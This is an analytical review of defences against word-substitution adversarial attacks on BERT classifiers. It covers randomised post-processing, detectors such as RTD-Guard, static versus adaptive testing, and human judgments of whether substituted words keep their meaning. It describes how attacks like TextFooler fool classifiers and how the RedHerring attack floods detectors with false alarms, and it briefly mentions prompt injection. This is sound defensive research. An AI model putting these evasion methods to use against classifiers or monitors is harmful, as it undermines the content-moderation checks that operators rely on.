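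Replacing an adversarial word can restore the original only if the original is in the defender's candidate set for that word. It always is when attacker and defender use the same word vectors and the same similarity threshold, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions. If the attacker accepts a similarity of 0.4 and the defender requires 0.5, the original may not be in the set. Hauser and colleagues therefore recommend the step only against attacks whose threshold is at least as high as the defender's.

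Even when the original word is among the candidates, a random draw seldom picks it. With 50 candidates, the chance that a copy restores a particular word is 0.4 × 1/50, or 0.8 percent. The step must therefore work mostly by replacing the attack's words with random neighbours, which are usually less harmful because the attack searched its candidates for harmful words.

Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, give a further reason why random changes can undo an attack. An attack chooses each replacement based on the earlier ones, so the replacements work in combination, and random changes disrupt that combination. They tested this on 1,000 AG News texts that TextFooler had altered to fool a convolutional network. When they replaced 40 percent of the words with an "unknown" marker, the network classified half of the adversarial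 texts correctly again, and its accuracy on unaltered texts stayed above 90 percent. Replacing words with random synonyms worked better than using the marker.

One example in the paper is a news item about a security flaw in web browsers. The network labelled it Sci/Tech with 99.0 percent confidence. TextFooler replaced "flaw" with "weakness" and "features" with "hallmarks", among other changes, and the label became World with 54.2 percent confidence. Classifying the randomly altered copies returned the label to Sci/Tech with 93.6 percent confidence, although none of the three copies printed in the paper restores the full original. "Flaw" comes back in two of them and "features" in one. One copy reads "blue users at risk" where the original had "puts".

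### How many copies are enough

Hauser and colleagues varied N from 4 to 32 and measured the share of reverted attacks, the percentage of successful adversarial texts that post-processing classified correctly. The attacks had queried only the augmented classifier, so this is a static test. The table gives averages over repeated runs, with PWWS and BERT-Attack restricted to a word similarity of at least 0.5.

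| Dataset and attack | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 92.13% | 92.49% | 92.81% | 92.97% |
| AG News, PWWS | 75.39% | 76.27% | 78.24% | 76.57% |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 78.70% | 79.94% | 80.17% | 81.07% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 83.94% | 85.33% | 85.81% | 86.26% |
| Yelp, PWWS | 74.31% | 75.88% | 76.37% | 76.96% |
| Yelp, BERT-Attack | 68.56% | 70.50% | 70.81% | 71.31% |

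Going from 4 copies to 32 costs eight times as much computation and gains less than three percentage points in every row. The mathematics of averages explains why. For a random copy x and a wrong class j, let

g_j(x) = l_correct(x) − l_j(x)

be the lead of the correct class. Ideally, the system would average this lead over every possible copy and revert the attack if the average is positive for all wrong classes. There are far too many copies for that, so it uses a sample of N. The sample average is correct on average, and its typical error shrinks with the square root of N.

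Suppose the true average lead is 0.5 and single copies scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. The system then gets this text wrong 37 percent of the time with one copy, 25 percent with four, 17 percent with eight and 3 percent with 32. Because additional copies help a great deal with borderline texts like this one, the nearly flat rows of the table suggest that few adversarial texts are borderline. For most of those still misclassified at N = 32, the wrong class probably has the higher average score over all possible copies, so adding more would not correct the error.

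Classifying several randomly altered copies reverts fewer TextFooler attacks on Yelp than on AG News. One likely reason is that attacks on Yelp need fewer changes, and a copy is more likely to leave a small number of changes intact. In the adversarial texts collected for adversarial training, TextFooler had replaced 16 percent of the words on Yelp and 24 percent on AG News.

### Masking instead of substituting

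Hauser and colleagues tested whether any random disturbance would work as well as substitution. They replaced randomly chosen word pieces with BERT's mask token, the placeholder for hidden words in pre-training. The table compares the two methods, with reverted shares averaged over TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack.

| Alteration | AG News: clean accuracy | AG News: reverted | Yelp: clean accuracy | Yelp: reverted |
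|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% substituted, N = 8 | 93.84% | 82.9% | 96.59% | 77.2% |
| 5% masked | 93.62% | 63.2% | 95.19% | 59.0% |
| 10% masked | 92.14% | 62.8% | 93.98% | 61.4% |
| 20% masked | 87.30% | 57.3% | 90.53% | 60.8% |
| 30% masked | 76.25% | 50.0% | 86.91% | 59.3% |

Substitution reverts about 20 percentage points more attacks than masking 5 percent of the text, and it harms clean accuracy less. Heavier masking barely helps on Yelp and does worse on AG News. However, the comparison is biased towards substitution because the classifier had been trained on substituted words, but not masked ones, during augmentation.

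Masking only 5 percent of the text reverts about 60 percent of attacks, even though it often misses every substituted word. If an attack changed five words, all five stay in place with a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. This suggests that many adversarial texts lie so close to the classifier's decision boundary that changing almost any word can move them back across it.

### Accuracy on ordinary text

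The post-processing step also alters harmless texts, and a classifier that has never seen such garbled wording makes more mistakes on them.

| Classifier | AG News: clean accuracy | Yelp: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.57% | 97.31% |
| Ordinary training, with post-processing | 87.89% | 94.50% |
| Augmentation | 94.82% | 97.10% |
| Augmentation, with post-processing | 93.84% | 96.59% |

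Post-processing raises the error rate on AG News from 5.4 to 12.1 percent without augmentation, but only from 5.2 to 6.2 percent with it. Hauser and colleagues conclude that augmentation should always come first, even though post-processing alone reverts many attacks.

This conclusion may hold only for loose candidate sets. Wang, Xiong and He add up logits in almost the same way but do not retrain the classifier. On AG News, with 25 copies and 60 percent of the words replaced, BERT's clean accuracy fell only from 94.9 to 94.6 percent. They choose replacements from WordNet synonyms and at most six close neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors, while Hauser and colleagues allow every word with a similarity above 0.5. The narrower choice probably explains most of the difference in results. Using more copies may also help, although accuracy in tests on the convolutional network had levelled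 off by about ten copies.

### Computation and changing answers

With N = 8, the classifier does eight times as much computation for every text. A graphics card can process the copies together as one batch, which limits the delay but not the amount of computation. Augmentation, by contrast, adds computation only during training.

The other drawback is that the method can label the same text differently on different runs. Clean accuracy hardly varied over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points on AG News and 0.06 on Yelp, but the label of an individual text can vary much more. With eight copies, the borderline text in the calculation above would get the wrong label about one time in six. Hauser and colleagues accept this for spam filters and fake news detection, where the aim is to be right as often as possible, but they rule the method out for applications that need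 a deterministic answer.

### Other defences that randomise the input

A year earlier, *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced Random Substitution Encoding, which also uses random synonyms both in training and afterwards. Each training pass replaces every text with a new altered version, so the amount of training data stays the same. The trained system classifies only one altered version of each text it receives, with no summing or voting across copies to offset an unlucky choice of synonyms. On film reviews, this method raised a convolutional network's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 13.5 to 81.2 percent, while clean accuracy remained at about 88 percent. The experiments covered three older types of network but not BERT.

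Sample Shielding removes words instead of replacing them. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, draw 100 random samples, each containing 30 percent of a text's words, and take a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. The method doesn't need retraining or a list of synonyms, so it can protect a classifier that someone else runs. In a static test on AG News, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.7 to 75.5 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 99.6 to 94.5 percent. Sampling whole sentences worked better for BERT on long film reviews and left clean accuracy there intact. It failed on short news items, where accuracy under TextFooler reached only 29.6 percent.

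Rusert and Srinivasan reason that attacks change few words, so a small sample is likely to miss them. This can be only part of the explanation, because if an attack changed four words out of 40, a 30 percent sample would miss all four only about 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴). On average, one word in ten is adversarial in the samples, just as in the full text. Most samples contain some of the adversarial words but not the whole combination, which fits Wang, Xiong and He's explanation of why random changes work.

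The samples also differ from one another, so the outcome varies between runs. Rusert and Srinivasan repeated the vote 100 times on attacked film reviews, with 30 samples each time. Median accuracy was above 80 percent for every attack, and the lowest accuracy in any run was 75 percent. They did not test the shortest texts, where a 30 percent sample may contain only a few words.

*RMLM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds a second BERT that repairs the text after random changes. The system first corrupts about a quarter of the word pieces. Half of these become random synonyms, and most of the rest become mask tokens, "unknown" markers or random pieces. The second BERT, trained to recover the original wording, then produces two rewritten versions. The classifier scores both, and the system uses the answer with the higher confidence. This takes far fewer classifier passes than the RanMASK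 defence, which classifies 100 masked copies to obtain a mathematical guarantee.

On AG News, RMLM raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 39.0 to 81.0 percent and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. It was less successful on SST-2, a collection of short extracts from film reviews, where accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8 to 52.6 percent and clean accuracy fell from 91.0 to 87.9 percent. A short text gives the second BERT little context for recovering a corrupted word.

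The table sets the methods side by side.

| Method | Random change | Versions classified | Answer | Changes to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step defence | 40% of eligible words substituted | 8 | largest sum of logits | yes |
| Randomized Substitution and Vote | 60 to 80% of words substituted | 25, plus the original | largest sum of logits | none |
| Random Substitution Encoding | random synonyms | 1 | that version's label | yes |
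| Sample Shielding | 70% of words removed | 100 | majority vote | none |
| RMLM | 25% of word pieces corrupted, then repaired | 2 | more confident version | yes, and a second BERT |

The success rates of these methods cannot be compared, because the attacks had different settings and only some could query the complete defended system.

### Detecting attacks instead of correcting them

If random changes often flip the label of an adversarial text but seldom that of an ordinary one, a flip suggests an attack. Wang, Xiong and He's system compares the label from the altered copies' summed logits with the label of the unaltered text. If the two differ, it reports an attack and gives the label from the altered copies. An operator can then reject the text or pass it to a human moderator.

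Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, found the same fragility inside the network. They masked up to 20 words of a text, one at a time, and measured how far the vector representing the whole text moved. In tests on two relatives of BERT, it moved about 1.9 times as far for adversarial texts as for ordinary ones. The ratio was nearly the same whether they masked random words or the most important ones. This is not very surprising on AG News, where 20 random words make up almost half of an average news item and will usually include some adversarial ones. The choice of words mattered more for detecting attacks. Against TextFooler on AG News, with RoBERTa as the classifier, a detector scored 0.775 using random words and 0.887 using words picked by gradient.

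RTD-Guard, from Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, locates suspicious words with ELECTRA, a language model whose pre-training consists of spotting words that another model has swapped in. This is close to the task of spotting an attacker's substitutions, so ELECTRA needs no further training. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious word pieces and queries the classifier twice, once with the original text and once with the masked one. If c is the class predicted for the original text x, and x′ is the masked text, the score is

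S = (p_c(x) − p_c(x′))²

and RTD-Guard reports an attack if S exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item, and BERT's label changed from Sci/Tech to World, with 54 percent confidence. After RTD-Guard masked most of the inserted words, BERT labelled the item Sci/Tech again, with 96 percent confidence. The probability of World therefore fell from 0.54 to at most 0.04, so the score is at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

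Masking the most important words can cause false alarms, because in an ordinary text those words carry the meaning, and masking several of them can change the label. Selecting words with ELECTRA avoids this problem because the model picks out words that do not fit their context, which in ordinary texts are often names or rare terms. Deleting the selected words, or replacing them with a language model's predictions, worked about as well as masking them.

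RTD-Guard outperformed six other detectors on stored adversarial texts against BERT in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack. It checked 2,444 news items in 35 seconds, while WDR, a detector that deletes every word in turn, took 384 seconds. The main limitation Zhu and colleagues name is that each language needs its own version of ELECTRA.

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detection rate is high. RTD-Guard detected 97.5 percent of TextFooler's texts on AG News with its threshold set to flag 10 percent of ordinary texts. Suppose a service receives 100,000 texts, of which 100 are adversarial. At those rates, RTD-Guard would catch about 98 of the adversarial texts and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks.

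This trade-off is steep in RMLM, which reports an attack when two rewritten versions of the input get different labels. On SST-2, false alarms lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. Skipping the check when the classifier's confidence was low reduced the loss to 0.3 points, but also cut the share of adversarial texts detected from 30 to 6 percent.

An attacker can also trigger false alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) alters texts so that a detector reports an attack while the classifier still gives the right label. A moderator who keeps seeing alarms about correctly classified texts may stop trusting the detector or switch it off. Rusert tested three detectors: WDR, UAPAD (which checks whether a small fixed disturbance changes the label), and the word-frequency method from 2020. Their average accuracy fell by 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the dataset, with the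 largest drop on short texts. The majority vote of three human annotators agreed with the detector on 41 percent of the altered texts, compared with 87 percent of unaltered ones. Rusert did not test RTD-Guard or Randomized Substitution and Vote, but both also rely on how the classifier's output changes when a text is altered.

Retraining WDR on such texts helped little, but a simple confidence check helped more. Ordinary attacks tend to leave the classifier with low confidence, while RedHerring does not, so the system can ignore alarms about texts that the classifier labels with high confidence. On AG News, this raised the word-frequency detector's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9 to 82.6 percent, but lowered its accuracy on texts altered by PWWS from 96.8 to 88.9 percent, because some real attacks also produce a wrong label with high confidence.

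## How the figure below five percent was measured

With both steps in place, TextFooler's success rate falls from 84.99 to 3.93 percent on AG News and from 90.47 to 4.37 percent on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues measured this on 1,000 test texts from each dataset, using BERT-base-uncased, which ignores capitalisation. Because post-processing results vary slightly between runs, they ran it ten times for each combination of dataset and attack. The table gives the average attack success rates against the full defence and two partial ones.

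| Dataset and attack | No defence | Post-processing only | Augmentation, then 5% masked | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 84.99% | 10.32% | 14.11% | 3.93% |
| AG News, PWWS, restricted | 16.38% | 5.00% | 4.61% | 2.55% |
| AG News, BERT-Attack, restricted | 20.72% | 5.59% | 7.52% | 3.73% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 90.47% | 6.07% | 10.23% | 4.37% |
| Yelp, PWWS, restricted | 33.26% | 5.22% | 4.62% | 2.54% |
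| Yelp, BERT-Attack, restricted | 49.53% | 7.35% | 7.38% | 4.86% |

"Restricted" again means that the attack may only use replacements with a word similarity of at least 0.5.

Post-processing accounts for most of the reduction. Alone, it lowers TextFooler's success rate to 10.32 percent on AG News and 6.07 percent on Yelp, and adding augmentation lowers it by another 6.4 and 1.7 percentage points respectively. Augmentation is still useful because post-processing reduces clean accuracy more without it. The low combined figure therefore depends mainly on how the researchers tested post-processing.

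The five percent limit is easy to meet for PWWS because the restricted attack succeeds against the augmented classifier in only about 10.6 percent of attempts. A further step only has to revert slightly more than half of the adversarial texts, and even masking 5 percent of the word pieces does that.

### Reconstructing the test

The published numbers are detailed enough to work out which system the attacks queried. Suppose an attack makes M attempts against the augmented classifier and succeeds K times. The researchers store the K adversarial texts and run them through post-processing, which reverts a share r of them. The success rate that remains is

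S = (K / M) × (1 − r)

For TextFooler on AG News, the success rate against the augmented classifier is 52.37 percent and the reverted share with eight copies is 92.49 percent. The formula gives 52.37% × (1 − 0.9249) = 3.93%. On Yelp it gives 29.79% × (1 − 0.8533) = 4.37%. Both results match the published rates.

The other four combinations match as well. The percentages are consistent with the augmented classifier having labelled 951 news items and 970 reviews correctly, so the table can show numbers of texts.

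| Dataset and attack | Texts that fooled the augmented classifier | Share reverted | Texts left, on average | Published rate and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 498 of 951 | 92.49% | 37.4 | 3.93% ± 0.41 |
| AG News, PWWS | 102 of 951 | 76.27% | 24.2 | 2.55% ± 0.31 |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 177 of 951 | 79.94% | 35.5 | 3.73% ± 0.29 |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 289 of 970 | 85.33% | 42.4 | 4.37% ± 0.39 |
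| Yelp, PWWS | 102 of 970 | 75.88% | 24.6 | 2.54% ± 0.15 |
| Yelp, BERT-Attack | 160 of 970 | 70.50% | 47.2 | 4.86% ± 0.33 |

The standard deviations also match. The reverted share for TextFooler on AG News has a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points over the ten runs, and 52.37 percent of 0.79 is 0.41.

The combined rates therefore come from a static test, which applied post-processing only after the search had ended. A direct test would have produced different texts, and its success rate would not have depended on the 498 texts in the first row.

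Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this only near the end of the paper, where they leave a test of the whole system "up for future investigation". The attacks did query the augmented classifier, so they tested the augmentation step directly. The 52.37 percent was therefore measured against an attacker who can respond to the defence, unlike the further drop to 3.93 percent.

In the invented film review, the attack stopped after two replacements, and post-processing then restored the label "positive". A static test records this as a failed attack. If TextFooler had been querying the whole system, the label it received would still have been "positive", and it would have gone on to replace "clever".

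In a static test, post-processing also cannot raise the attack's success rate above 52.37 percent, because the test leaves out texts on which the original search failed. A direct test has no such limit. The success rate might be lower than 3.93 percent because random scores mislead the search, or much higher because the search continues until the whole system gives the wrong answer.

Hauser and colleagues expect the whole system to remain hard to attack, because random scores make it difficult to find the right words to replace. There is some doubt about this, since BERT-Attack still fooled BERT most of the time when it replaced words in random order. But that attack used exact scores to choose among the candidate replacements for each word, and an attacker facing the two-step defence would have only noisy scores. It is therefore still unclear how the system would perform in a direct test.

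### What a static test can measure

The static result applies to an attacker who can query the augmented classifier without post-processing and then submits each finished text to the full system once. This could happen if the classifier's weights leaked, or if an operator added post-processing after attackers had prepared their texts. The test is demanding in one respect, because its attacker can practise on the exact classifier, while many real attackers would have to use a similar model.

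The defence works well against such an attacker. On AG News, the attack still succeeds on about 37 of the 951 correctly classified items, which leaves 914 correct answers out of 1,000, compared with 143 for undefended BERT. The true accuracy of the full system is probably about one percentage point lower than 91.4 percent, because post-processing also introduces errors on unaltered texts, which the attack success rate does not count.

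The result also shows that adversarial texts are fragile. In *Word Level Robustness Enhancement*, Huang, Yang and colleagues likewise use random changes to counter adversarial ones. This fragility helps a defender who faces a fixed collection of adversarial texts, but it does not show that more robust ones are hard to find. An attack that stops at the first change of label does not search for them.

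### Retraining BERT is enough to do well

Si and colleagues ran a control experiment that shows how misleading it can be to test a model on stored attack texts. They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, attacked it and stored the altered reviews. They then fine-tuned more copies of BERT on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Changing the seed adds no defence. They tested each new model on the stored reviews and also ran a new attack against it.

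The experiment used 488 long reviews from the film website IMDB and the 1,821 short extracts in the SST-2 test set. The table gives the percentage of texts that each model classified correctly.

| Dataset and model | TextFooler: stored texts | TextFooler: new attack | PWWS: stored texts | PWWS: new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, attacked model | 3.48% | 3.48% | 23.36% | 23.36% |
| IMDB, first retrained model | 76.64% | 1.64% | 69.88% | 25.61% |
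| IMDB, second retrained model | 76.23% | 2.46% | 65.78% | 30.12% |
| SST-2, attacked model | 5.66% | 5.66% | 19.17% | 19.17% |
| SST-2, first retrained model | 45.36% | 3.46% | 44.98% | 18.73% |
| SST-2, second retrained model | 45.80% | 2.97% | 45.63% | 20.26% |

On IMDB, the first retrained model was 76.64 percent accurate on the stored TextFooler texts, but only 1.64 percent accurate when TextFooler attacked it directly. On the stored texts, retraining appeared to cut TextFooler's success rate from 96 to 21 percent, but under direct attack the rate was 98 percent. Results for RoBERTa were similar.

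Si and colleagues conclude that stored texts exploit weaknesses specific to the model they came from, which even a model that differs only in its random seed does not share. Classifiers trained on adversarial texts also did well on stored texts and badly against new attacks. The group found that some papers on defences did not specify which kind of test they had used, and wrote to several authors to find out.

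The comparison with the two-step defence is inexact because Hauser and colleagues changed the texts and kept the classifier's weights fixed, whereas Si and colleagues changed the weights and kept the texts. The reverted share of 92 percent is also higher than any share retraining achieved. Still, in both experiments a text counts as harmless once a small disturbance stops it from fooling the classifier, and the retrained models show that this count can be high without any defence.

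The 2021 paper does not include a useful control, which would have been to train a second augmented classifier with a new seed and test it on the stored texts without post-processing. If that classifier had classified three quarters of them correctly, changing the seed would have given most of the apparent benefit of post-processing, even though a new seed does nothing against a new attack.

Current research on large language models has the same problem. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that fixed test sets overestimate how well defences work against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The choice of test can also change which defence ranks higher. On one of the models in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026),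 the defence that did better against fixed attacks let through 57.4 percent of adaptive attacks, while the other let through 37.0 percent.

### The defender knew the attack's threshold

Both steps of the defence used the same similarity threshold as TextFooler. Any word the attack could insert might therefore have appeared in the augmented training data, and post-processing could always restore the original word.

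A defender would have to guess the threshold. Setting it too high leaves some of the attacker's words outside the candidate sets, while lowering it covers more of them but also puts words further from the original meaning into the training texts and the altered copies. Hauser and colleagues say that the augmentation step adapts easily to other candidate sets, which is true if the defender knows what those sets are.

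The added limit on word similarity also made PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE much weaker before any defence was in place:

| Attack on undefended BERT | AG News: original | AG News: restricted | Yelp: original | Yelp: restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% | 92.23% | 33.26% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% | 93.47% | 49.53% |
| BAE | 14.27% | 0.32% | 31.50% | 0.41% |

On AG News, the restriction removed about three quarters of the successes of PWWS and BERT-Attack. The success rate of PWWS fell by 62.4 percentage points, from 64.95 to 2.55 percent, and 48.6 of those points came from the restriction. With the restriction, BAE succeeded on only three or four texts per dataset, because few words satisfied both the new limit and BAE's own strict limit on sentence similarity.

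There is a good argument for restricting the attacks, since a changed label may be correct when a replacement is nowhere near a synonym. Hauser and colleagues consider most of the original attacks' replacements to be of this kind. The argument is weaker for a spam filter, because a spammer wants the message to get through and make sense to its reader, and does not care whether each word has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the one it replaced.

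The combined results do not show how the defence performs against PWWS, BERT-Attack or BAE in their original form, when it would face words outside its candidate sets. The group instead tested stricter limits, which weaken the attacks, and the combined rate fell below one percent at the strictest setting.

Another test removed the minimum sentence similarity that TextFooler had to maintain. Its success rate against both steps was then 4.49 percent on AG News and 5.04 percent on Yelp. The Yelp figure exceeds five percent by too little to matter. The results mainly show that the sentence similarity check, as TextFooler applies it, did little to limit the attack.

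### What varied over the ten runs

Each of the ten runs drew new random copies of the same stored texts and gave them to the same classifier. The standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.41 percentage points therefore reflect only the randomness in post-processing. Two other sources of variation are probably larger.

The figure depends partly on which texts were tested. BERT-Attack's 4.86 percent on Yelp corresponds to about 47 of 970 reviews, and two more would have pushed it over five percent. The sampling standard error is up to 0.7 percentage points, so another random sample of the same size could easily give anything from 3.5 to 6.2 percent.

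Training is the other source of random variation. The paper gives a single success rate for each augmented classifier, with no standard deviation, so readers cannot tell how much the rate would change with a new seed. Si and colleagues' results suggest it could change by several points. They tested three BERT models and three RoBERTa models, with only the seed differing within each group. Under new PWWS attacks on IMDB, the BERT models scored between 23.36 and 30.12 percent, and the RoBERTa models between 15.98 and 27.46 percent.

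If each of the 498 news items that TextFooler altered successfully had the same 7.5 percent chance of fooling the full system, the number that did so would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5.9. The published standard deviation corresponds to only 3.9 items, and the other five combinations show a similar shortfall. The chances must therefore be very unequal, with most texts almost never fooling the system and a small group doing so regularly.

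An adversarial text that fools the full system once will fool it again on a new draw about 70 percent of the time, according to a rough calculation over all six combinations. The remaining four percent or so therefore consists largely of the same texts from one draw to the next, and an attacker who found one could use it repeatedly with a good chance of success.

### Later versions of the claim

The 2021 abstract states that post-processing reduces the success rates of "state-of-the-art attacks" to below 5 percent, but does not mention the stored texts, the matched threshold or the restriction on the attacks. Someone who reads only the abstract could reasonably think the figure covers all four attacks as originally published, run against the complete system.

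The figure changed between versions of the paper. The version submitted for review in November 2021 gave limits of 4, 5 and 8 percent on three datasets, so five percent described the results on AG News and Yelp but not on the third. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2023) published the final version as *Bert is Robust! A Case Against Word Substitution-Based Adversarial Attacks*, a five-page paper at ICASSP, a signal processing conference. Its abstract gives no success rate for the combined defence.

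*Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2021 paper as evidence that BERT is difficult to attack. It repeats that the defence lowers attack success rates to less than 5 percent, but omits all the conditions on that figure. It also describes the study as being about "four-word substitutions", apparently a misreading of its four word-substitution attacks.

Their own experiment shows how little one can learn from the figure about BERT without the defence. They attacked a BERT classifier for tweets, using its gradients to find the important words, and tried to make it stop recognising negative tweets. The attack succeeded on 5,046 tweets, or 64.86 percent of those the classifier had labelled negative, and changed two words on average. They also counted an attack as successful if the classifier's confidence in the negative label fell below 0.5. Some replacements were reasonable,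 such as "atrocious migraine" for "terrible headache", but others were not, such as "awesomely iffy" for "pretty bad quality".

This does not contradict the 2021 results, in which undefended BERT was just as easy to fool. The rate below five percent belongs to a particular defence under particular test conditions:

| Supported by the 2021 experiments | Not tested in them |
|---|---|
| Post-processing reverts 70 to 92 percent of stored texts that fool the augmented classifier | How often an attack succeeds when it queries the complete system |
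| The combined rate is below five percent for TextFooler, and for PWWS and BERT-Attack with a word similarity of at least 0.5 | The combined rate for PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE in their original form |
| The defence works when its similarity threshold equals the attack's | Its performance when the defender guesses the threshold wrongly |
| New random copies change the rate by less than half a percentage point (one standard deviation) | How much the rate changes when the classifier is trained again |

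## Whether the substituted texts keep their meaning

A word-substitution attack should change the classifier's answer without changing what the text means. Hauser and colleagues estimate that between 96 and 99 percent of successful attacks on BERT do not preserve the text's meaning. They asked people to judge single replacements and then calculated how often every replacement in a text would be acceptable. If they are right, BERT needs less protection than an attack success rate of 85 percent suggests.

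### What raters thought of single replacements

The group hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each attack, ten raters judged each of 100 pairs of an original word and its replacement, without any surrounding text. Five raters judged each of another 100 pairs in an eleven-word excerpt of the text, with the change highlighted. In both cases, raters scored how strongly they agreed that the replacement preserves the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), and the group averaged the scores for each pair.

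| Attack | Word alone: average | Word alone: above 5 | In context: average | In context: above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

Fewer than a quarter of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). PWWS matches TextFooler when words are judged on their own but does much worse when they are judged in context, because a WordNet synonym often belongs to a different sense of the word. BAE scores lowest despite having the strictest limit on sentence similarity, because its language model proposes words that fit the sentence, whether or not they are synonyms.

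In a trial run, many raters agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, so the researchers added a warning to the instructions and included test pairs to catch careless answers.

### From single replacements to whole attacks

Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every replacement in it is valid. Let p(i) be the share of successful attacks that change i words, and p(valid) the share of single replacements that raters accept. Then

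p(valid attack) = Σ p(i) × p(valid)^i, with the sum over all i.

For TextFooler, p(valid) is 0.24, so an attack that changes one word has a 24 percent chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8 percent (0.24²) for two words and 1.4 percent (0.24³) for three. Averaged over the number of words the attacks actually changed, it is about 4 percent for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2 percent for BERT-Attack and around 1 percent for BAE.

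The result for TextFooler depends heavily on texts with one or two changed words, which made up 11 percent of its stored training texts on AG News and 26 percent on Yelp. Even if all of these texts had one changed word and all the others had three, the formula would give only 3.9 percent on AG News and 7.3 percent on Yelp.

The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues admit this is false, but expect the true share of valid attacks to be even lower than the formula gives, because they think people are less likely to accept several changes together than each one separately. They also note that most of the attacks choose the last replacement for its high sentence similarity, so it tends to be milder than the earlier ones.

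However, when an attack changes only one word, that word is also the last, so its replacement is probably better than average. Texts also differ in how many good synonyms their words have. If raters accepted 44 percent of the replacements in half of the texts and 4 percent in the other half, the average would still be 24 percent, but two replacements would both be valid 9.8 percent of the time instead of 5.8. In the extreme case, where a text's replacements are either all valid or all invalid, roughly 24 percent of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. The estimate of 4 percent could therefore be several times too low, although most attacks would still fail the test.

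The cut-off of 5 is also debatable. If three raters choose "agree" (6) and two choose "somewhat disagree" (3), the average is 4.8, and the replacement counts as invalid although most raters accepted it. A cut-off of 6 would halve TextFooler's share to 12 percent. With only 100 fragments per attack, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points in either direction.

The raters also saw only fragments, never a whole text. Hauser and colleagues chose fragments because people comparing two long texts that differ in a few words tend to call them similar without reading closely. But highlighting a word encourages raters to compare strictly, and a short fragment leaves out context that might help a reader recover the meaning.

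### Ratings of whole passages

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) showed people whole passages and asked how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28. This result is less negative than the fragment study's, but still below the average of 4 that Morris and colleagues require.

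They then looked for limits at which people would agree on average, and chose minimums of 0.90 for word similarity and 0.98 for sentence similarity. With these limits and a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6 to 10.6 percent on MR, a collection of short film reviews, and from 93.2 to 5.3 percent on Yelp. The average rating rose to 4.18 on MR and 3.94 on Yelp. Most of the drop in success rate came from the limit on word similarity. Without it, the success rate on Yelp was 74.6 percent, compared with 22.9 percent without the sentence limit and 5.8 percent without the grammar checker.

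An attack stops once it finds a text that fools the classifier, even if that text is invalid, so the 96 percent does not rule out valid adversarial texts for the same inputs. On MR, the stricter attack still fooled BERT on about one review in ten, with texts that raters on average accepted.

### Few real synonyms among the candidates

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) used WordNet to classify the 26,600 word replacements in 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. Only 20.2 percent were synonyms of the original word as used in its sentence, while 75.4 percent were synonyms of the word in some other sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" would fit, but "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

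The counter-fitted vectors did worse by this count. The 30 nearest neighbours of a word that TextFooler had attacked included, on average, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in a wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. About 27 were none of these. The 30 candidates that BERT predicted for a masked word included, on average, 0.08 right-sense synonyms and 0.06 antonyms, so antonyms were almost as common as right-sense synonyms.

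This count is probably too strict. A program decided which sense each word had, and a candidate counted as a synonym only if WordNet listed it. Chiang and Lee did not ask people about the other 27 words. Since the raters in the 2021 study accepted about a quarter of TextFooler's replacements, a fair number of those 27 are probably acceptable.

Requiring a minimum word similarity removes some kinds of bad candidate but not others. Chiang and Lee scored how well word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other words, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The score was 0.98 for antonyms but only 0.63 for wrong-sense synonyms. For other forms of the same word it was 0.43, because these tend to be closer to the original than its real synonyms are. A higher threshold may therefore keep "recommends" as a replacement for "recommend" while excluding "commend".

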